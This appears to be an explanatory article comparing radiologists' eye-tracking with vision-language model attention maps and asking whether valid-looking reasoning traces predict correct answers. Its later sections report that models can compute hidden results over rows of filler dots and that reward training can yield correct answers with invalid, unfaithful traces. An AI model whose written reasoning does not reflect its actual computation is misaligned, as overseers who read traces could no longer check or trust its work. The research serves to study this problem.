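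Kok and colleagues then compared the two displays by having 78 medical students practise on 16 chest X-rays, half of which contained a simulated nodule. After each X-ray, a third of the students saw a search display, a third saw a decision display and a third saw no gaze feedback. On a final test without displays, the students who had received no gaze feedback got 69% of cases right, against 65% for the search-display group and 60% for the decision-display group. The data were inconclusive about whether the groups really differed, but neither display seemed to help.

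The search display could hardly help these students, because they already looked at practically all of the lung tissue. Across practice and the final test, there were only three nodules they never looked at. The decision display could have helped more, but only four of the 26 students who saw it said they had used it to think about their decisions. The trial also tested whether students could apply what they had learned to new images without the display, whereas the early studies tested whether the display improved a second look at the same image. The failure of the decision display in 2024 therefore doesn't overturn the early result. It suggests that beginners don't benefit from being shown where they hesitated if they don't know how to interpret that.

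### What expert gaze looks like

Experts generally look at an abnormality sooner than novices do, and their eyes pause fewer times and finish earlier. Waite and colleagues explain that novices spend more time on things that stand out but don't matter, such as the heart when they are searching for lung nodules. Differences in coverage are less consistent across studies. In the CT study by Williams and colleagues, experience was unrelated to coverage, search time or how soon the eyes reached a nodule.

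Eye movements can still be a good indicator of a reader's expertise. *New approaches to the analysis of eye movement behaviour across expertise* (Crowe, Gilchrist and Kent, 2018) cites a model that used them to separate expert from less experienced radiologists, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%. But people can acquire expert-looking eye movements without expert judgement. Waite and colleagues describe a study that compared radiologists, residents and radiographers, who take X-rays and check their technical quality but don't diagnose from them. The radiographers' eye movements didn't differ significantly from those of the senior radiologists, while the residents' did, yet the residents were more accurate than the radiographers.

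Crowe and colleagues found a similar mismatch when 18 students from non-medical subjects, ten medical students and seven experts looked for tumours in single slices of brain scans. They measured how closely any two people's eye movements matched in location, order and duration. The non-medical students' eye movements resembled the experts' slightly more than the medical students' did, but the non-medical students recognised only 68% of the slices with tumours, against 81% for the medical students and 95% for the experts.

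The same study offers some evidence that experts' gaze differs between right and wrong answers. Their eye movements were more alike when they answered correctly (0.58 to 0.59) than when they made errors (0.49 to 0.50). But the seven experts missed only five or six tumour slices between them. Crowe and colleagues also didn't control for how conspicuous each tumour was, so difficulty may explain the pattern. An obvious tumour attracts everyone's eyes and is easy to diagnose.

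A hospital that knows an experienced radiologist is reading its scans gains little from confirming that the radiologist's eyes move like an expert's, because they probably move that way during most of the radiologist's mistakes too. Gaze can identify those mistakes only if it differs between the same radiologist's readings, and it may need to be combined with information from the image. Crowe and colleagues mention a machine-learning study that predicted radiologists' errors on mammograms by combining their gaze with the texture of the image.

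### Finding an error or certifying a reading

Wu and Wolfe imagine a system that alerts radiologists, before they finish a case, if they haven't looked at a large region or if they looked at a spot for a long time without reporting it. Both warnings point to a place where a second look might reveal an error. The warnings can be useful even if they are often wrong, because rechecking normal tissue takes only a few seconds. But a radiologist who gets too many may start to ignore them or report healthy tissue as disease.

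Certifying a reading would be a much more demanding use of the same recording, because it would mean treating the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing was missed. In the invented example above, seven of the 20 missed nodules got only a short look and would have triggered no warning about dwell time. Good coverage doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. The students in the 2024 trial had looked at nearly every nodule but still got about a third of the final cases wrong.

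## Do attention maps show when a vision-language model is right?

Researchers disagreed about how to interpret attention before vision-language models became common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models and found that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Very different weights could also lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how explanation is defined. They proposed four tests, and the alternative weights did poorly on one of them, so the existence of such weights doesn't prove that the learned ones are useless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for using saliency methods to find which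 inputs mattered, because they are designed to measure that.

That dispute was about faithfulness, which is separate from whether a map predicts correctness. A map could show exactly which parts of the image the model used and still look the same for right and wrong answers.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

A common assumption is that a model is more trustworthy when its attention concentrates on one part of the image. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested this on three open models: LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, with about 7 billion parameters each, and PaliGemma, with 3 billion. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) They averaged each layer's attention over its parallel calculations and over the words of the answer, which left one map per layer. They then scaled the map so that the weights m_s on the image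 patches added up to 1, and measured its sharpness in two ways. One was spatial entropy:

H = −Σ_s m_s log m_s

Entropy is zero if all the attention falls on one patch, and it rises as attention spreads out. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, so attention spread evenly over all of them gives an entropy of log 576, or about 6.4. Attention split evenly between ten patches gives 2.3.

For the other measure, they kept only the patches holding the top 30% of the attention and counted the connected clusters, K:

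C = K − 1

A single focus gives a C of zero, and each additional cluster adds one.

Neither cluster count nor entropy predicted whether an answer was correct. Over 3,090 questions, their point-biserial correlations with correctness were 0.001 and −0.012, respectively. Both 95% confidence intervals lie between −0.05 and 0.05, which rules out all but a tiny correlation. Both measures also had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, for all three models on a benchmark that asks only whether an object is present, so the lack of correlation is probably not due to pooling different kinds of question.

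Neither measure accounts for where the attention falls, so a tight focus on the wrong object scores as well as a tight focus on the right one. The cluster count also penalises split attention, even when the question calls for it. In one of Mann and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5 was asked to count the baseball players in a picture that showed three. Its attention formed three separate clusters, as a good count seems to require, but the model answered "Four" and gave that word a probability of 92%.

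Simple measures might also discard useful information, so Mann and colleagues trained classifiers to predict correctness from attention. One that used 11 features of the maps was right 52% to 55% of the time, close to guessing. A larger one used the complete maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5, 18,432 numbers per answer, and reached an AUROC of 0.725 on the object-presence questions. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness, but not in a form that a person could see in a heat map. The larger classifier may also have partly learned which kinds of picture the model tends to get wrong. A classifier that used the model's hidden states did much better, with an AUROC of 0.956.

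*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two correlations on the same number of questions, and includes several of the same examples. It has the first paper's seven authors plus two others, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Why attention can be necessary and still predict nothing

The attended patches did matter to the answers. When Mann and colleagues masked the top 30% of them, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Masking the same number of patches at random would show how much of that loss comes from hiding the attended parts of the image rather than just any large part of it.

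An invented example shows how these results fit together. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about single objects and gets 700 right. It focuses on the correct object in 630 of its 700 right answers and in 270 of its 300 wrong ones. Of the 900 answers with good focus, 70% are right, the same as for all answers, so good focus doesn't help predict whether an answer is right. But if a researcher covers the object, the model has to guess, and its accuracy drops sharply. Covering the object removes information the model needs, but the model usually has that information even when it answers wrongly.

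Attention only gathers information, and a model can still go wrong in processing it. PaliGemma made this kind of mistake when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. The collar was plainly visible, and the model's attention formed a single cluster on the dog and was among the sharpest 15% in the dataset, but the model answered "No." Mann and colleagues converted the hidden states at each layer into word predictions and found that "Yes" gained ground over the first ten layers, then lost it by layer 14 of 18. They also examined the layer where each of the three models combined image and text most strongly. They attribute 48% to 82% of the growth in the correct word's lead at that layer to the small networks that process each token after attention.

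Mann and colleagues also suggest that two opposite patterns cancel each other out. In about 15% of the LLaVA-1.5 errors they examined, the model's attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. For example, the model focused on a chair but said there wasn't one. In about 22% of correct answers, attention had an entropy above 4.5, meaning it was more spread out than if it were divided evenly among 90 patches. Most of these questions were about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, and didn't require focusing on a particular part of the image.

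Both patterns would mislead someone who trusts sharp maps, but these percentages can't show that the patterns cancel out without data on how often attention is sharp in correct answers and scattered in wrong ones. Differences between object and scene questions also can't explain why sharpness failed to predict correct answers on the object-presence benchmark, where all the questions are of one type.

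### Attention to the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured whether attention fell on the part of the image that contained the answer. They used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each question, and counted any image patch that overlapped a box as evidence. They then compared attention on evidence patches with attention on other patches, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers, evidence patches received much more attention than the rest, even when the answer was wrong.

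This doesn't show how well attention to the right place predicts a right answer, and neither does the finding that radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between accuracy and attention on the correct option, in a benchmark of visual puzzles such as mentally rotating a shape or folding paper. This is far stronger than anything Mann and colleagues found for sharpness. But accuracy was only 35.7% even in the quarter of cases with the most attention on the correct option, compared with 16% to 25% for random guessing. The measure is also hard to use for checking an answer, because calculating it requires knowing which option is correct. And the attention may be partly a result of the choice, if a model attends more to an option it is about to pick.

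Liu and colleagues used attention differently, to help the model answer. They used 100 examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the human boxes. For each new question, they averaged the attention from those layers, smoothed it, and darkened the parts of the image that received little attention. The model then answered from the altered image. They tested this on questions about text in photographs, receipts, documents and infographics, and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

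| Model | Whose attention chose the highlight | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.5% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | its own | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | its own | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | its own | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | its own | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.3% | 83.2% |
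| InternVL3.5 14B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 79.3% | 82.9% |

All eight models improved, by 3.6 to 11.1 points. Four received highlights based on their own attention and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. The other four received highlights based on another model's attention, because extracting their own took too much memory. Their gains show that highlighting helps, but not that they had already found the evidence themselves.

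The instructions also changed, which may explain some of the improvement. With the highlighted image, Liu and colleagues told the models to use only words from the picture. That hint is useful when the answers are words in the picture and only exact matches count. A simpler instruction to focus on the relevant evidence changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction, but it didn't include the hint, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from the wording.

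Even when a model attends to the relevant part of an image, it may not extract the information it needs. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) examined this for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. A model might say that a red traffic light is green because its hidden states don't encode the red, or because they encode the red but the model fails to use it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers converted the hidden state of each image patch into a ranking of words and checked whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above the other colours in the object's region. They then trained a small classifier to combine the results from all layers. Both models they tested process the image before the question, so the question can't have influenced these hidden states.

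By this measure, the hidden states contained the necessary evidence in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. The classifier could be wrong in either direction, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds depend on an assumption about how the classifier behaves when the object becomes easier or harder to see. Even when the classifier can find the evidence, the rest of the model may not be able to use it easily.

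Veikherman and colleagues then increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the classifier had detected the evidence as when it hadn't. The result supports the idea that some errors come from failing to use available information, and that more attention to the relevant object can help. But a user who sees strong attention on the traffic light can't tell whether the model will answer "red" or "green".

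### When memory or text overrides the image

A model can also recognise what is in an image and then answer from memory. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on familiar images with small changes, such as a puma with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The tests also included optical illusions and specially made grids. All five models answered every question about the original images correctly, but on the altered images and patterns their accuracy averaged 17.05%. That average is raised by the illusions, where guessing gets 50%. Accuracy was about 11% across the six counting tasks alone, and about 2% for counting animal legs.

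About three-quarters of the answers matched the one that the familiar version would suggest. The pictures apparently contained enough usable information about legs, since a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the output of the models' vision encoders (the components that first process an image) with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the background more than doubled the models' average accuracy, to 38.14%, apparently because the background had helped them recognise the familiar subject and recall the usual number instead of counting. Vo and colleagues didn't measure attention in these closed models, but their results suggest why focusing on the right object might not be enough, since a model could focus on all five legs and still answer "four".

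Sometimes the missing information isn't in the image. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, asked four open models factual questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, animals and plants. To check whether a model recognised the subject, they asked whether the image showed that subject, and then whether it showed each of three similar alternatives. To pass, the model had to answer yes to the first question and no to the other three. If it passed but got the factual question wrong, they asked that question again with the subject's name included.

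In one example, a model recognised a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia, but said it came from the east coast of North America. Such failures were common. On the questions about well-known people and things, the models failed to recognise the subject in 9% to 23% of cases. In another 37% to 38%, they recognised it but got the fact wrong even when given the name. In a further 14% to 21%, they answered correctly once given the name. An attention map centred on the moth would show at most that the model had attended to it, not whether the model had learned where the species lives.

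Attention is more informative when the model has to choose between an image and a text. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, gave four open models 2,000 questions about images, together with a caption-like document. When the document contained the right answer, the models were right 92.5% to 94.2% of the time. When it contained a plausible wrong answer, accuracy fell to between 24% and 54%. Their figures imply that the models would have scored about 68% to 75% from the image alone, so the contradicting text often turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

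Basavaraj and Chandel measured what share of a model's attention went to the image rather than the text. Among questions with a false document, a low share predicted that the model would follow the document, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.77, so the share was a moderately good sign of whether the model would be right. But comparing the share across different situations is misleading. Three of the four models paid slightly more attention to the image in their later layers when the document was false than when it was true, yet they were right far less often. Basavaraj and Chandel treat attention as a correlate and draw no conclusion about what causes the errors.

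### How far the comparison with gaze holds

Gaze and attention both show where information may have come from, but not how the reader or model interpreted it. The radiologists in Manning's study looked at the nodules they missed for an average of three seconds, and PaliGemma focused on the dog that was wearing a collar but answered that it wasn't. Expectations contribute to errors by both radiologists and models. Most radiologists searching for lung nodules missed the gorilla, and most models that recognised a puma wrongly said it had four legs.

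Even there, the models resemble the radiologists only partly. Almost all the radiologists in Williams and colleagues' study noticed the breast mass when it was on a list of possible findings. When Vo, Dang and colleagues asked models directly whether an altered subject was the normal version, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right only 25.11% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the radiologists' list included the correct finding while the models' question suggested the wrong answer. But the models' results show that a direct question doesn't always overcome a model's bias toward the normal version.

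The biggest difference is that a radiologist who never looks near a small nodule in a CT scan will almost certainly miss it, whereas a vision-language model's encoder processes every patch of an image before the language model's attention selects among them. The encoder can also mix information between patches, so a patch that gets little attention may still affect the answer through its neighbours. An attention map therefore has no close equivalent to a radiologist's good coverage of a scan.

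A gaze recording also contains a single path, with a duration for each pause. But LLaVA-1.5 produces 1,024 attention maps for every word it writes, one for each of the 32 attention calculations in each of its 32 layers. It matters which map is used, because Liu and colleagues found that some layers were much better than others at locating the evidence. Attention weights also have no duration. A radiologist who looks longer at a spot has more time to think about it, but the model doesn't spend more computing time on a heavily weighted patch.

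Researchers can, however, investigate a model's errors much more directly than a radiologist's. They can mask patches, increase attention to an object, or read the hidden states. The hidden states contained the evidence in 70% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors. This is a different measurement from the matching figure for missed nodules, which shows only where the radiologists looked.

### Larger and newer models

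Mann and colleagues studied small models because their test requires access to a model's internals. They acknowledge that attention may be more closely tied to correctness in larger models, or in closed ones with more training on human feedback. Some of the other findings do extend to larger models. Liu and colleagues report how well attention located the evidence in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In these models, an evidence patch received more attention than another patch 79% to 85% of the time. These figures measure how well attention finds the relevant part of an image, not whether sharper attention goes with correct answers in a larger model.

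Researchers outside the companies that make closed models can usually study only the models' answers. Vo, Dang and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from 2025, showed similar biases on altered images. More recently, Basavaraj and Chandel tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 of their questions, and its accuracy was 96.8% with a true document and 60.2% with a false one. A newer and more capable model can still follow a false text over a clear image. Without the model's attention weights, nobody outside Google can check whether a low share of attention on the image predicted those errors.

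## Does valid-looking reasoning come with a correct answer?

Checking whether each step in a reasoning trace is right is difficult in practice. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that displays its full trace, can write pages of text about a small problem. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suspect that people read only parts of such a trace, recognise phrases that a human solver might use, and conclude that the reasoning is sound. Ordinary language is also ambiguous, so careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence is an error or an idea that the model later drops. A second language model can grade the steps, but it also makes mistakes.

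Some researchers avoid these problems by training models on artificial tasks with a rigid format, in which a program can check every step. However, the models are usually small and the tasks narrow.

### Counting organs in a salt marsh

Puduppully and colleagues took their synthetic mathematics problems from a generator called iGSM. Here is one of them, slightly reworded. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine). Each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has two walruses. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

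All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing each result by 23 and keeping only the remainder. Every number therefore stays between 0 and 22. The correct trace gives each quantity a letter:

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| w, ilea per manatee | 18 |
| A, manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q, salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 |
| m, organs per manatee | Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 |
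| z, organs per salt marsh | A × m = 336, which becomes 14 |

The answer is 14. The walruses are a distraction. The problem doesn't define a manatee's organs, so the solver has to infer that they are its ilea plus its salivary glands.

The checking program applies four tests to a trace. Every letter must be defined before the model uses it. Each step must use exactly the quantities the problem requires. The arithmetic must be right, so 21 × 16 = 15 would fail. The trace must end with the quantity in the question. The program separately compares the model's answer with the correct one.

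Suppose a model calculates the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w. It is adding the number of manatees in a marsh to the number of ilea in a manatee, which makes no sense. But A and Q are both 21, so the step still gives 16 and the final answer is still 14. The trace fails the second test, although every number in it is correct.

### Familiar problems and harder ones

The model that Puduppully and colleagues trained only on valid traces has 124 million parameters and learned from problems of up to 15 operations. Their counts at three levels of difficulty give the probabilities in both directions:

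| Operations | Right overall | Right after a valid trace | Right after an invalid trace | Right answers that had an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 96.0% | 32% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 93.7% | 32% | 31.6% |

At 15 operations, validity and correctness nearly coincide. By 23, almost a third of right answers have an invalid trace, mainly because invalid traces rise from 1% to 58% of all traces. But the chance of a right answer after a valid trace falls by less than six percentage points.

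On the hardest problems, 384 of the 750 invalid traces with right answers passed every test of syntax and arithmetic. Most of these reached the right answer by luck, as in the salivary-glands example. In 234, the wrong step happened to produce the right value. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero, which erased the error. Such luck is unusually common in iGSM, which has only 23 possible values and where always answering zero scores about 15%. Errors in ordinary calculations with larger numbers would probably cancel less often. Nearly all of the other 366 traces contained something the program couldn't parse, such as a letter the model had never defined.

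The model also sometimes gave a wrong answer after a valid trace. In one problem, which used modular arithmetic, an enclosure held two geckos with six bones each, seven crocodiles with none and one lizard with eight. The model used all six numbers but multiplied the crocodiles by the lizard's bones and the lizard by the crocodiles' bones, and got 22 instead of 20. The trace passed because the program checks which quantities a step uses, not how the step combines them. This kind of mistake explains all 20 wrong answers after valid traces on problems with 15 operations, and 124 of the 132 on problems with 20 operations. With a stricter checker, a valid trace would almost always have meant a right answer. This is expected, since a fully correct derivation can precede a wrong answer only if the model writes down something other than what it derived.

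The 31.6% figure was stable when Puduppully and colleagues retrained the model, even for twice as long, but it may not hold for a better model. The creators of iGSM had reported that their own model, built with the same recipe, gave a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the hardest problems, compared with 39.7% for Puduppully and colleagues' model. At most 23.2% of the original model's right answers can therefore have had an invalid trace.

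### Training on the wrong reasoning

Puduppully and colleagues varied how much of each training trace they scrambled. For another model, they replaced each trace with one from an unrelated problem. The final answers in the training data were always correct.

| Traces used in training | Right, up to 15 operations | Right, exactly 15 | Right, 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
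| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The model with swapped traces got 82% of the familiar problems right without writing a valid trace. For example, when asked about the bones of a shark, it wrote three lines about canned peas and chicken wings, all equal to zero, and then correctly answered 11. But the model that wrote no trace did slightly better, so the swapped traces apparently contributed nothing. Both models could solve short problems without help from a trace, but on problems with 15 or more operations, they did little better than always answering zero.

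The scrambled traces did help, and they had some meaning. In one, the readable part began by using the correct values, 13 and 22, for two quantities that the model had never properly defined. Both values appeared in the scrambled opening, which the model seems to have used to store results. The checker rejects the whole trace because of its opening, even when the rest is sound. Accuracy fell as the scrambling increased, and models trained on traces with at least 75% of their sentences scrambled solved fewer than 5% of the 15-operation problems.

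A model can also write tidy traces, with no unnecessary steps, because the traces it was trained on were tidy. The iGSM paper reports that its model calculated only the quantities it needed, and presents this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, including unnecessary ones. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, against 99.9% for the standard model. It was less accurate on those problems (86.5% against 98.8%) but more accurate on the hardest ones (68.7% against 58.0%). That advantage may be noise, because two training runs of the standard model also differed by about ten points on the hardest problems. There is still no sign that the tidier model was more reliable on unfamiliar problems.

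### Finding a way through a maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Beyond Semantics*, using mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken to reach it plus estimated steps left to the goal. It then closes that cell and adds its neighbours to the list. Each line of a trace recorded one of these operations, with the cell's coordinates and both step counts.

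The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters to write such a trace, followed by a path. Their checker replayed the trace and rejected it if, for example, the model explored a wall, closed a cell that wasn't on the list, or gave a path that didn't match its own search. It accepted any legal route to the goal as correct, even if it wasn't the shortest.

One model, trained on mazes without loops, solved 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of its correct paths had a valid trace. Another, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct paths had a valid trace. In a separate test of a model trained on fewer mazes, only 51.8% of the correct paths for the longest searches had a valid trace.

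Figures from Valmeekam and colleagues imply that when the random-wall model wrote a valid trace, its path was correct about 97% of the time across all five types of maze they tested. After an invalid trace, its path was correct about 10% of the time. Some of that very large gap may reflect differences in difficulty between the mazes. The researchers conclude that trace validity doesn't reliably predict a correct path, because if it did, every correct path would have a valid trace. But that argument is about how often correct paths have valid traces, and a reader judging an answer by its trace needs to know how often valid traces come with correct paths.

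The 97% depends partly on the rule that the path must match the search. In another 6.7% of responses, the search followed all of A*'s rules but the model then gave a different path. A reader who checked only the search would have accepted those too, in which case as few as 83% of the accepted answers might have been correct.

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their models further with reinforcement learning, which made outputs more likely if they earned a reward, in this case for a correct path. The random-wall model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Across all the mazes, a valid trace still meant a correct path about 99% of the time. But answers after an invalid trace were now right about 53% of the time, up from 10%, so an invalid trace was a much weaker sign of a wrong answer. The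 same training did not reduce validity in the model that had learned from loop-free mazes, so the decline isn't inevitable.

Studies of reasoning in ordinary language offer similar evidence. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, in which people marked the errors in models' solutions to school mathematics problems. Models rewarded only for the final answer during training got about as many answers right as those rewarded for each step, but they more often reached a right answer through wrong steps.

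Swapped traces worked far better in mazes than in arithmetic. On loop-free mazes, a model solved 10.0% when trained without traces, 79.9% when trained on correct traces, and 83.3% when trained on traces from unrelated mazes. On the random-wall grids, the model solved 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with correct ones, and a second pair of training runs gave a similar gap. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks become harder in different ways. In their explanation, longer arithmetic problems need more sequential steps, which a model may be unable to complete without writing down useful results, while unfamiliar mazes change the layout of a grid that stays the same size.

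The benefit of irrelevant traces may also depend on starting with an untrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The content of the traces mattered on an unfamiliar type of maze with long corridors, where the model solved 78.2% after training without traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. On an unfamiliar cave-like type, though, both kinds of trace reduced accuracy.

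### When the trace leaves out the last step

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested small pretrained models on questions about a text. A trace contained only the type of question and the facts needed to answer it. For example, one question asked where Morus Hasratyan also worked while he was employed at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. A correct trace would classify this as one job happening "during" another and quote the sentence saying he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

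Bhambri and colleagues trained some models on correct traces and others on traces with the wrong type and the wrong facts, always followed by the right answer. For example, one incorrect trace cited a job at a Royal Air Force college, but the answer after it correctly named a museum. Neither kind of training was consistently better. On questions about overlapping dates, Qwen3-1.7B got 63.9% right after training on incorrect traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. On real search queries, it got 20.3% right after training on incorrect traces and 26.3% after training on correct ones.

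For the models trained on correct traces, Bhambri and colleagues also report how often a correct trace came before a wrong answer. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the accuracy after a correct trace:

| Questions | Model | Right overall | Right after a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 48.2% |
| Overlapping dates | Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 57.2% |
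| Search queries | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 5.2% |
| Search queries | Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 6.9% |
| Simple stories | Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Simple stories | Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.5% |

A correct trace weakly predicted a correct answer on the questions about dates, and barely predicted one on the simple stories. On the search queries, a correct trace tended to go with a wrong answer. That result is so odd that it may come from how the researchers scored the answers or the traces. Strict scoring also explains some of the errors on the date questions, since Llama's average rose from 40% to 57% on a measure that gives partial credit.

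The link between valid traces and correct answers is much weaker in this study than in arithmetic and mazes, probably because these traces don't determine the answer. A valid iGSM trace ends with the answer, and a valid maze trace determines the path. A valid trace in this study only identifies the relevant facts, which the model can still misread. The model can also cite the wrong facts and still answer an easy question correctly.

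Bhambri and colleagues conclude from a statistical test that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent. But the test only failed to detect a relationship, and for one of the two models the result was fairly close to significant (a test statistic of 2.93, against a threshold of 3.84). They also ran the test on models trained on incorrect traces, where a relationship is least likely.

### Dots in place of words

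Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, are the clearest case of a useful trace without any valid steps. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) recount that replacing a commercial model's reasoning with dots gave no benefit in 2023, and that dots helped small models with special training in 2024. More recent large models benefit from dots without special training.

Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion), on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The models wrote no reasoning, but the researchers put filler between the question and the answer. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on sums that required recalling one fact. On chains of simple equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's rose from 18% to 36%. Dots, numbers in order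 and letters in order worked about equally well, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less.

The hidden states at the filler positions contain information about the calculation, even though the filler text does not. Brauer and colleagues converted these states into words and numbers and recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared in the hidden states early in the row of dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, although the dots in the output looked the same.

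Not every large model can do this. The 2026 study *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested 13 recent models on arithmetic and found the largest gains in Gemini 3 and Claude Opus models and no significant gain in GLM-5.

### Should anyone read the tokens as thoughts?

Kambhampati and colleagues think that calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking" gives people false confidence in the answer, so they prefer the neutral name "intermediate tokens." They point out that the training of reasoning models typically rewards correct answers regardless of the text before them, so that text need not be a valid derivation. Phrases like "aha" and "wait a minute" may only imitate how people write when they work through a problem.

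They offer a tentative alternative. For a given task, there may be some extra text that makes the model more likely to solve it:

P(solves the task | task + extra text) > P(solves the task | task alone)

Training could teach a model to produce such text whether or not a person can make sense of it. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared this to mumbling words to jog one's memory. The position paper allows that the tokens sometimes have an interpretable meaning, but says that readers can't rely on this and that trust should come from checking the answer itself.

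Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, telling Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Apple's 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on some puzzles. Bubeck dismissed the paper, attributed the collapse to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially those from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest systems.

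The studies of trace validity are open to the objection about size. DeepSeek V3 has more than 5,000 times as many parameters as Puduppully and colleagues' model, which was never trained on ordinary language. A model trained only on irrelevant traces will naturally produce irrelevant traces, and this is weak evidence about a model trained on millions of human explanations. The three studies also aren't independent, because Kambhampati is an author of all of them.

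Their strongest result is that a trace can help a model without being valid. They don't show that validity is uninformative, and the arithmetic and maze data suggest that it is informative. There is also evidence that written steps can correspond to what happens inside a large model. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 solve equations in words, each intermediate value appeared in its hidden states just before the model wrote it down. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the steps' meaning is only a coincidence, though it doesn't settle whether the steps produced the answer.

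Bubeck's reply concerns whether models get the right answer, but a model can become more accurate while its traces become less valid, as the random-wall maze model did. Larger models don't necessarily produce text that matches their computation more closely either, since recent large models have learned to calculate over a row of dots. Bubeck also cited OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and said that the company had released the chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine, the company released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Mathematicians can still check the proof, but nobody outside the company can check whether the original trace was valid.

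## Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

A valid proof guarantees its conclusion even if the model guessed the answer first and wrote the proof afterwards, but most answers don't come with a proof. If a model's trace gives several good reasons for a diagnosis but something else decided it, a reader who checks those reasons isn't checking what led to the diagnosis. Faithfulness therefore matters to anyone judging such an answer, although a faithful trace can still lead to a wrong one.

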